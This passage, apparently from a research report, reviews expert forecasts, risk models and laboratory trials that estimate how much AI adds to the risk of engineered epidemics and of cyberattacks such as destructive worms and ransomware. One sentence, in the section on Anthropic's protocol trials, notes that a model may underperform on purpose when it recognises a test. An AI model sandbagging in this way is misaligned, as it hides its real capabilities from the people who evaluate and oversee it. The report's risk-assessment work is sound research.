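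The institute chose the superforecasters for their accuracy on other subjects, and their similar answers suggest that specialists' enthusiasm for their own field does not explain the result. This check is only partial, because generalists who know little virology may rely on what the same specialists have written. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, estimates from human experts in this field are uncertain because groups of experts diverge. The outcome in 2028 will not show whether this panel was right, because a year without an epidemic is 99.7% likely on one estimate and 98.5% likely on the other.

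Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute study, which used SecureBio's test. SecureBio benefits if people regard the test as a useful warning of danger, which is a reason to ask why the study featured it so prominently. However, the forecasts came from the respondents, who gave similar estimates for some other capabilities.

Related estimates also provide little independent confirmation. Luca Righetti, another co-author, separately modelled epidemics started by lone attackers and put the annual risk at 0.15%, rising to 1% with AI help. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) drew partly on a survey that the institute helped to run. Righetti also warns that experts can reach vastly different conclusions from similar models, as two researchers did in published estimates of nuclear terrorism.

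### A comparable study of computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports the closest cyber equivalent, a pilot survey on computer worms that the Centre for the Governance of AI ran with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026. Only 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters took part in each wave. They had read an early version of the report, so its arguments may have influenced their answers.

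A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. The survey covered worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017. Both used attack methods that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Such methods, which Halstead and Righetti call "elite exploits", work against widely used software, spread without any action by the victim and let the attacker run programs with extensive control over the machine. The researchers conclude that developing these exploits is the main obstacle to a major worm attack, and most respondents agreed.

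Respondents compared two scenarios for 2026. In the first, AI stopped improving. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit within three months. By default, anyone could download the models, which had no safeguards. The median probability of at least one worm attack with $10 billion or more in damage was roughly three times as high in the second scenario. Median expected damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

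This design comes closer to a causal estimate than the one in the epidemic study. Its baseline holds AI fixed, whereas the epidemic study's baseline includes whatever AI progress respondents expected. The condition also describes what people could do with AI's help rather than a test score, and the forecast covers the following year, which leaves less time for other changes. The condition is still partly a sign of broader AI progress, because AI that could help a quarter of these hackers would probably have other abilities useful to attackers and defenders.

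The survey also covered two policies. One would keep models proprietary and add safeguards, and the other would give trusted defenders four months' access to an unrestricted model before its public release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough to repair vulnerable systems, and others thought skilled attackers could get around the safeguards. The epidemic panel's more optimistic result depended partly on DNA screening, a control on physical supplies with no obvious counterpart for software.

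The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Halstead and Righetti called the dates conservative because of Mythos's much stronger ability to develop exploits. When they wrote, they did not think the assumed level had been reached, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available, but they could not rule out that such a version would reach it.

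The increase in probability depends on the baseline as well as the multiplier, so the fivefold rise in the epidemic study and the threefold rise in the cyber study do not show that AI adds more to biological risk. If NotPetya was the only worm to cause $10 billion of damage between 1998 and 2023, the baseline for such attacks is about 4% a year. Tripling it would add about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for the epidemic. However, the epidemic would be far more severe. At $10 million per death, 100,000 deaths are equivalent to $1 trillion of damage, or 100 times the threshold for the worm.

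Expected damage gives a rough way to compare the epidemic and worm forecasts. An extra 1.2% chance per year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people adds 1,200 expected deaths a year, or about $12 billion at the same value per death. This is broadly the same order of magnitude as the increase in the worm survey. But 100,000 deaths is the minimum for the epidemic forecast. If the average epidemic above that threshold killed a million people, the added damage would be $120 billion a year, which is probably more than the increase from worms.

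## Risk models built from expert estimates

The epidemic and worm surveys asked respondents for the probability of a whole disaster. A risk model calculates the overall risk from estimates of its parts, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has built such models for cyberattacks, and Righetti has built one for biological attacks by individuals.

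### Multiplying the parts

SaferAI's general account of its method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, uses four quantities for each kind of attack: the number of attackers (*N*), the attempts each makes in a year (*A*), the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm from a success (*H*). Multiplied together, they give the expected harm:

Expected harm per year = N × A × P × H

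Experts estimate each quantity first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers with AI of a stated capability. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times |
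| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $32.4 million | 3.24 times |

The expected harm more than triples, even though no quantity rises by more than half. AI could therefore add a great deal of harm without giving attackers any dramatic new ability.

The single figures don't show how unsure the experts are. Suppose that with AI the chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, and the harm is equally likely to be $200,000 or $1 million. If the two are independent, the total has a 25% chance of being $3.6 million, a 50% chance of being $18 million and a 25% chance of being $90 million. The mean is still $32.4 million, but there is a 75% chance that the total is well below it. In a real study, experts give a range for every quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values, repeating this many thousands of times to estimate how likely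 each possible total is.

The result also depends on whether the quantities are correlated. Skilled attackers may succeed more often and also choose richer victims. If success and harm in the example are always both low or both high, the only possible totals are $3.6 million and $90 million, and the mean rises to $46.8 million.

### The IDEA protocol and the first pilot

SaferAI collects its estimates with the IDEA protocol, a form of Delphi study whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the material and privately write a first estimate with their reasons, then discuss one another's answers and revise their own. The researchers combine the final answers mathematically, so the group does not have to agree. In the full version, each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between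 the two limits.

A pilot in March 2025 tested whether experts could use this protocol to turn an AI model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) into a probability of real harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a criminal group attacks a very large company. The researchers asked about only one of the scenario's six parts, the creation and use of malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI, and the researchers gave the experts that figure as a starting point.

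The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The experts considered five puzzles, with solve times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they assumed it was the hardest puzzle an AI model could reliably solve, then estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, including five for discussion.

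The estimates rose from 25% to between 30% and 35% with the models then available, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. If nothing else about the attack changed, expected harm would grow proportionally, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 in the second.

These figures come from very few people, who disagreed widely. The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. The researchers also excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question, which may have left only five complete sets. Nobody noticed the misreading until after the workshop, although the discussion phase is partly meant to catch such mistakes.

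### Nine models of cyberattacks

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published the first full application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the best units of a leading state. They chose scenarios that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to become more harmful with AI.

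The researchers split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network, moving through it and copying data out. They included a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Experts estimated the chance of success at each included tactic, assuming the attacker had succeeded at the one before, and the model multiplied these chances.

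In the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the baseline assumes ten criminal groups that each attack 200 businesses a year and succeed 6.4% of the time. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so total losses are about $102 million a year.

The researchers then checked whether the result was plausible. By their numbers, each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year in ransoms before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade brought in as much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis counted for 2024. The inputs were much less certain than this agreement suggests. Estimates of the average ransom ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, partly because the sources covered different companies and years.

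For the estimates with AI, the researchers added a second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They defined two levels of AI. The first matched the best published results in late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and another model found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. The second was a "saturated" level, at which AI could solve the hardest tasks the researchers had selected from both benchmarks. By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* had rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best score was already about 93%, which meant AI had nearly reached the saturated level on that benchmark.

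Neither benchmark suits every part of an attack. The researchers had no good test of skill in negotiating a ransom, so they used Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker can lock a victim's files. They conceded that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

Human estimates were expensive to collect. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and these nine worked only on ransomware against smaller businesses. Even that one model required 50 sets of estimates from each person, because it had ten quantities and the experts considered five levels of AI ability for each. For all nine scenarios, the researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five invented security specialists, and one human expert looked through the results for implausible values. The changes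 below are based on those machine estimates:

| Attack | Attacker | Expected yearly harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | Amateur | Higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three people | Higher |
| Theft and sale of login details | One to three people | Higher |
| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Criminal syndicate | Higher |
| Ransomware, smaller business | Criminal syndicate | Higher |
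| Ransomware, large business | Criminal syndicate | Lower |
| Sabotage of a mid-sized power company | State-level group | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large power company | State-level group | Higher |
| Espionage against an arms manufacturer | Leading state's top unit | Lower |

The amateur fraudsters gained most because AI already writes convincing personal messages and collects information about victims. Otherwise, the researchers found no clear link between attackers' skill and how much they benefited from AI. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the models. In the data-theft model, for example, AI led to many more attacks but did not make each one more likely to succeed. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because more attempts would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure.

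Expected harm was higher again at the saturated level, where AI can solve the hardest benchmark tasks. In the language model's explanations, the increase often came from AI getting past a narrow bottleneck. For the attack on a large power company, its explanation was that late-2025 AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but AI at the saturated level probably could.

The two decreases imply that AI makes some attackers less dangerous, which is hard to believe. The language model's output included a possible reason: unreliable AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided, whereas the language model's ranges tended to be narrow and symmetrical. For a quantity such as damage, their method calculates the mean by adding the lowest value, four times the best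 guess and the highest value, then dividing by six. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of $1 million and limits of $0.1 million and $10 million. Its mean is $2.35 million. If the estimate with AI has a best guess of $1.2 million and limits of $0.8 million and $1.6 million, its mean is only $1.2 million. The mean falls by almost half even though the best guess rises by a fifth. The same effect may have hidden part of the increase in the other scenarios.

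### Human and machine estimates

The risk model of ransomware against smaller businesses is the only one with estimates from both experts and a language model. For the probabilities, the language model's answers were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. For numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars, its answers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the increase in total harm based on the experts' answers was in some cases more than ten times that based on the language model's. The language model's estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore also be too low.

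There is no outcome to check the experts' estimates against, however, and some of their answers were odd. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline. Another gave the same answers for every level of AI ability. Experts who took others' disagreement seriously might give wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation between width and distance averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another.

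The language model also made mistakes, sometimes estimating less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions stated that this AI could also solve all the easier ones. Its five invented specialists agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps only because a single model produced all five sets of answers.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and their disagreement was greater for harder benchmark tasks. Some doubted that technical help would bring in many new ransomware gangs, because operators lend their software only to partners they trust. LockBit, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available code.

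In the machine estimates for all nine scenarios, the four quantities contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so knowing any one of them exactly would still leave the total very uncertain. For ransomware against smaller businesses, the most likely total was about $103 million a year with late-2025 AI (90% range: $9 million to $1.7 billion) and $196 million at the saturated level ($30 million to $2.9 billion). Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help set priorities.

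### Distance from a catastrophe

These ransomware losses are far below the thresholds for catastrophe in the expert surveys. Even $2.9 billion is less than 3% of the $100 billion threshold that LEAP and the MIT Delphi study used, and that total would come from many attacks costing around a million dollars each.

The sabotage of a large power company would be a much bigger event, with about a million customers losing power and direct losses in the billions of dollars, though far short of $100 billion. This could pass the threshold in SB 53, a California law that defines a catastrophic AI risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. All nine models measure harm only in dollars, so they do not estimate whether such a blackout would kill the 50 people needed to meet LEAP's lower threshold.

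*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a much larger cyber figure because its baseline is all cybercrime, which it takes to cause $500 billion in damage worldwide each year. It calculates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion to that. Its authors chose most of the inputs themselves, as an illustration. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing, invoice fraud and common malware, and the paper warns that a large annual total does not mean any single incident would reach the SB 53 threshold. The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the $68 billion would fall to about $31 billion.

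### Lone attackers and epidemics

Righetti's 2025 model covers individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It has six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of scientific training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who would still be caught or stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
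- the number of deaths if it does.

The first four quantities have separate values for people with different training. Righetti estimated the quantities using past cases of bioterrorism, comparable rare events in other fields, a forecasting survey, and interviews with biologists and biosecurity specialists.

In the main AI scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. An expert panel also judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. The scenario assumes no new safeguards. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. These are the central figures, with 90% ranges in brackets:

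| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

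By Righetti's figures, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which the report values at about $100 billion, the level at which a harm counts as severe under OpenAI's safety framework. The 12,000 is a probability-weighted average. In almost every year nobody would die, but a rare epidemic might kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. If AI also helped attackers discover dangerous new viruses, expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year.

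In the model, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have little training in biology, and Righetti assumes they are less likely than specialists to attempt an attack. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a judgement about motives, which researchers cannot check by testing AI models.

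The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths, half of Righetti's estimate. The two figures are fairly close for such an uncertain subject, but the reviewers could see the model when they answered, and its numbers may have influenced theirs. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the experts who checked their cyber baselines.

Righetti's totals may also be too low as estimates of expected deaths. The 14,000 is the median of the simulated results, and the upper end of the range is more than 20 times as high. "Expected deaths" normally refers to the mean, which is probably several times the median in a distribution this skewed. Multiplying the central estimates of an epidemic's probability (1.05%) and death toll (2.5 million) already gives about 26,000.

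The model covers only one route to a biological disaster and leaves out states, laboratory accidents and agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% cover all human-caused epidemics, so it is reasonable that Righetti's are lower.

Specialists have long debated whether this kind of calculation suits terrorism. Engineers developed it for machines, and terrorists, unlike machines, can respond to new defences by switching methods. The usual advice, which Righetti summarises, is to keep such models simple, discuss the threat in words as well as numbers, and include experts with a representative range of views.

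### What the estimates can be checked against

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) argues that the evidence for cyber and biological models differs in kind as well as in amount. Researchers have records of attempted cyberattacks, how often they succeed and the damage they cause, so they can correct a wrong estimate. There are effectively no modern cases of sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can improve their reasoning and state how unsure they are, but they have no outcomes to test their estimates against.

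Cyber researchers can also run realistic tests. In one, AI models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In ten attempts each, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed it, GPT-5.5 completed it twice, and Mythos Preview completed it six times. The paper finds no single biological test that covers a whole attack, still leaves room for models to score higher, and has been independently confirmed.

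The closest biological equivalents are Anthropic's trials, in which people write laboratory protocols with or without AI. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without AI, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance. A model may also perform worse on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested. The paper therefore concludes that the evidence does not yet support a capability threshold for biology, though it proposes one for cyber risk.

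This argument holds best for ordinary cybercrime, which makes up most of the known cases. Even there, the records are incomplete. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, while worldwide damage is estimated at $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Attackers rarely reveal their failures, so success rates are especially uncertain. An AI model's performance on the simulated network may also differ from its success against a real company.

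There is also some evidence on biological risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that the absence of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. If the annual chance of a lone-attacker epidemic were 10%, there would be only a 0.5% chance of 50 years without one. But if the annual chance were 0.15%, as in Righetti's baseline, the chance of 50 years without one would be 93%, so the absence of attacks is weak evidence about whether a figure that low is correct. Laboratory trials can measure one of the six quantities, the share of people who could make a virus, but the number who would want to use one remains a matter of judgement.

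### What splitting an attack gains and loses

A risk model sets out its reasoning step by step, so critics can dispute one number and see how much the total changes. The cyber study, for instance, showed that its experts disagreed more about how many criminals would take part than about whether their attacks would work. Researchers can also use new evidence about one step to update the whole estimate without surveying experts again about the others.

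Multiplying estimates together also multiplies their errors. If five quantities could each be too high or too low by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 32 in the worst case. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the typical error in the result is a factor of just under five. But a panel that is too impressed by AI will probably overestimate its effect at every step, and those errors will not cancel.

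Experts may also forget that the steps are connected. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and succeed 90% of the time at each of two steps, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. On average, half of all groups pass the first step. Most of those groups are skilled, so 82% of them pass the second step, and 41% of all groups complete both. An expert who used the 50% average for each step would estimate only 25%. Both SaferAI and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* ask for conditional probabilities to avoid this mistake, but experts still have to make the adjustment in their heads.

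A model that treats an attack as a simple chain of steps can also understate the risk when attackers have more than one way to complete a step. If a phishing email gives a 20% chance of getting into a network and a software flaw gives an independent 10% chance, an attacker who tries both has a 28% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). A model that includes only phishing would put this step at 20%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that the same error would make biological attacks look less likely than they are, because some of their stages can also be completed in more than one way.

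The models can also omit whole pathways. None of the nine cyber models covers a worm like NotPetya. Choosing scenarios partly by how common they have been favours frequent crimes over rare disasters. The method also works poorly for attacks that do not yet happen. If no amateurs currently sabotage power stations, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and any multiplier still gives a forecast of zero. Experts would instead have to estimate an absolute number with nothing to compare it to. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not respond, which both raise the estimates.

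Because of these gaps, comparing the totals does not show whether cyber or biological risk is greater. Righetti's scenario adds about $100 billion of expected harm a year, roughly a thousand times the baseline in the ransomware model for smaller businesses. But the ransomware model covers ten criminal groups, while Righetti's covers anyone in the world who might start an epidemic alone. A fairer comparison would need a similar model of a destructive worm or a long national blackout, with deaths included.

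## How the forecasts have compared with results

Ten years of results would barely test the best-known forecasts of catastrophe. The baseline in the 2025 epidemic study is a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI matches top virologists. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely, and then saw ten years without such an epidemic, would give the lower rate a probability of only 53%. It would take almost 250 years without one for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

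An epidemic within a decade would be stronger evidence about which figure is right than a decade without one, because an epidemic is nearly five times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower. But investigators might never establish that people caused an epidemic, let alone that AI helped.

Intermediate forecasts, such as when AI will pass a particular test or how much it will help a beginner in a laboratory, are easier to test than forecasts of catastrophe because the results arrive within months or years. A forecaster who gets them right may still be wrong about catastrophe, which also depends on attackers' motives and on defences.

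### When AI would match virologists

The median respondent in the epidemic study did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Experts thought most of the capabilities in the study would arrive between 2030 and 2040. AI reached one of them, on a virology test, at least five years before the experts' median date, so a government that had scheduled its safeguards around that date would have been too late. The Forecasting Research Institute considers it likely that by mid-2025 AI had also reached a second, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

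Some of the error may come from misjudging virologists rather than AI. The institute measured the human teams in response to the survey's findings, so respondents probably had to guess how well a team would score. Anyone who expected a team to score far above the individual specialists' average of about 22% would have predicted a later date for AI to match it.

Anthropic reports that its Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts on the test to scoring comfortably above them within a year. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

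### The Active Site trial

A high score on a written test does not show that a model can help a beginner do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site (formerly Panoplia Laboratories) tested whether models could do so in a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial. Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

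Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

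Five people completed all three with the internet alone, and four did so with AI. Before these results were available, Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict them:

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

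The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The full panel's main mistake was overestimating the success rate of the group with AI, which it put at 27%. Four of the 77 people in that group succeeded, so the true rate for similar novices could plausibly be as high as 13%, less than half the forecast. The panel's forecast of 12% for the internet-only group is within the trial's margin of error, but its predicted gain of 15 percentage points from AI is not, because the data are compatible with a gain of at most about seven points. Righetti's model of lone attackers assumed a gain of ten points, but for science and engineering graduates.

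The trial is less conclusive about AI's relative effect on the success rate. The 95% interval runs from AI cutting the rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, a range that includes the doubling the superforecasters predicted. The trial therefore shows that AI did not make large numbers of novices competent within eight weeks, but AI may still have helped them.

There were signs that AI helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better at 21. The researchers also combined all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical one by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis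 after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The trial may overstate or understate the danger outside the laboratory. Its participants had free access to equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and spend that time learning to use the models well. Trained biologists may also gain more from the models than novices, as Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

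### Who forecast the trial best

Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, but the evidence that they were better forecasters is weak. Parry and colleagues compared them with the specialists as a whole and found p-values of 0.24 for the AI group and 0.73 for the internet-only group, so differences of that size would often arise by chance. The gap between virologists and everyone else on the AI group was closer to significance, with a p-value of 0.065. These tests compare means, which a few extreme answers can shift, whereas the published forecasts are medians.

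The researchers also repeatedly drew new panels at random from the respondents. In more than 75% of the draws, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The order is therefore more likely than not to be real, but the share is well below the 95% that researchers usually look for.

A more basic limitation is that all the forecasts were about the same trial, so someone who happened to expect low success rates would have done well on most of the questions. The 15 most accurate respondents (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) were ranked on 12 questions, which provide much less evidence of skill than 12 unrelated questions would.

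The virologists' forecast of 30% for people with only the internet was more than four times the actual rate. Perhaps people who have done such work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. Specialists had long disagreed about what novices could do without AI, and METR considers the result on that question one of the trial's main benefits.

### How the trial changed estimates of risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By Parry and colleagues' count, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although they write in their summary that most forecasters lowered theirs slightly. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

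A small change is reasonable if novices account for only part of the risk. The forecast also covered accidents, state programmes and attacks by trained biologists, and the trial included none of these. Forecasters took a similar view of a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models:

| Success with AI in the repeat | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, against 5% without AI | 0.7% |
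| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift would thus roughly double the risk, in their view.

The forecasters did not expect uplift on that scale soon. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because some of the 2025 failures seem to have come from bad advice that newer models no longer give.

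In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by SecureBio and RAND in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyzed the DNA-assembly task using laboratory notebooks and participants' conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill. The reanalysis found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA, and some then used them. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

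Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who used the wrong materials might have failed anyway because of clumsy laboratory work. Still, their finding weakens the argument that tacit knowledge, skill gained through practice rather than reading, will keep novices from succeeding however good the models become. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

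No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have reported results by early November 2026. Active Site has scheduled a follow-up for later in the year, according to Hindustan Times. Such trials are slow to produce. The first cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Much of the newer evidence covers models working alone. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. These tasks cannot show whether a person would succeed at laboratory work with a model's help.

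The follow-up will test the 7% forecast only roughly. In a group of 77, 7% would be about five successes, and the 11% forecast for 2030 would be eight or nine. A trial of this size could not reliably distinguish between those rates, but it would easily detect a rise to 25%.

### Accuracy in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a broader check because its questions covered many unrelated events. In September 2025, the organisers published a review of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions concerned biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI progress, but not cyberattacks.

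The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The similar totals conceal some differences between subjects:

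| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | gave it 2.3% | gave it 8.6% |
| Average for that result and three AI test scores that also came true | gave them 9.7% | gave them 24.6% |
| Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024 | expected $4.50 | expected $3.50 |
| Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 | expected 0.32 million | expected 0.60 million |

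Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected less change than the specialists in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. The same tendency may have helped them forecast the result of the Active Site trial, in which AI made little difference.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the recent trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slowly changing quantities and about unlikely events, which did not happen. A very low forecast scores well when an event does not happen, whether its true chance was 0.1% or 3%. Good scores on such questions are therefore little reason to trust a low estimate of catastrophe.

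The organisers also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of the risk of disasters by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results so far therefore give no reason to trust either the optimists' or the pessimists' long-term forecasts more.

Forecasting skill could still be relevant to estimating long-term risk. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, especially when several are about AI test scores that rose together, and an imprecise measure can hide a real correlation. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

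### Cyber forecasts and events

Researchers have had fewer chances to test cyber forecasts. The closest parallel to the virology error is in the survey on computer worms. The median expert expected AI to enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2029. Halstead and Righetti soon called those dates conservative because of Anthropic's Mythos model.

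This does not yet show that the forecast was wrong. Finding out would require a trial like Active Site's that recruited hackers instead of biology novices and gave them an unrestricted model. The laboratory result is a good reason not to assume that users could achieve everything the model can.

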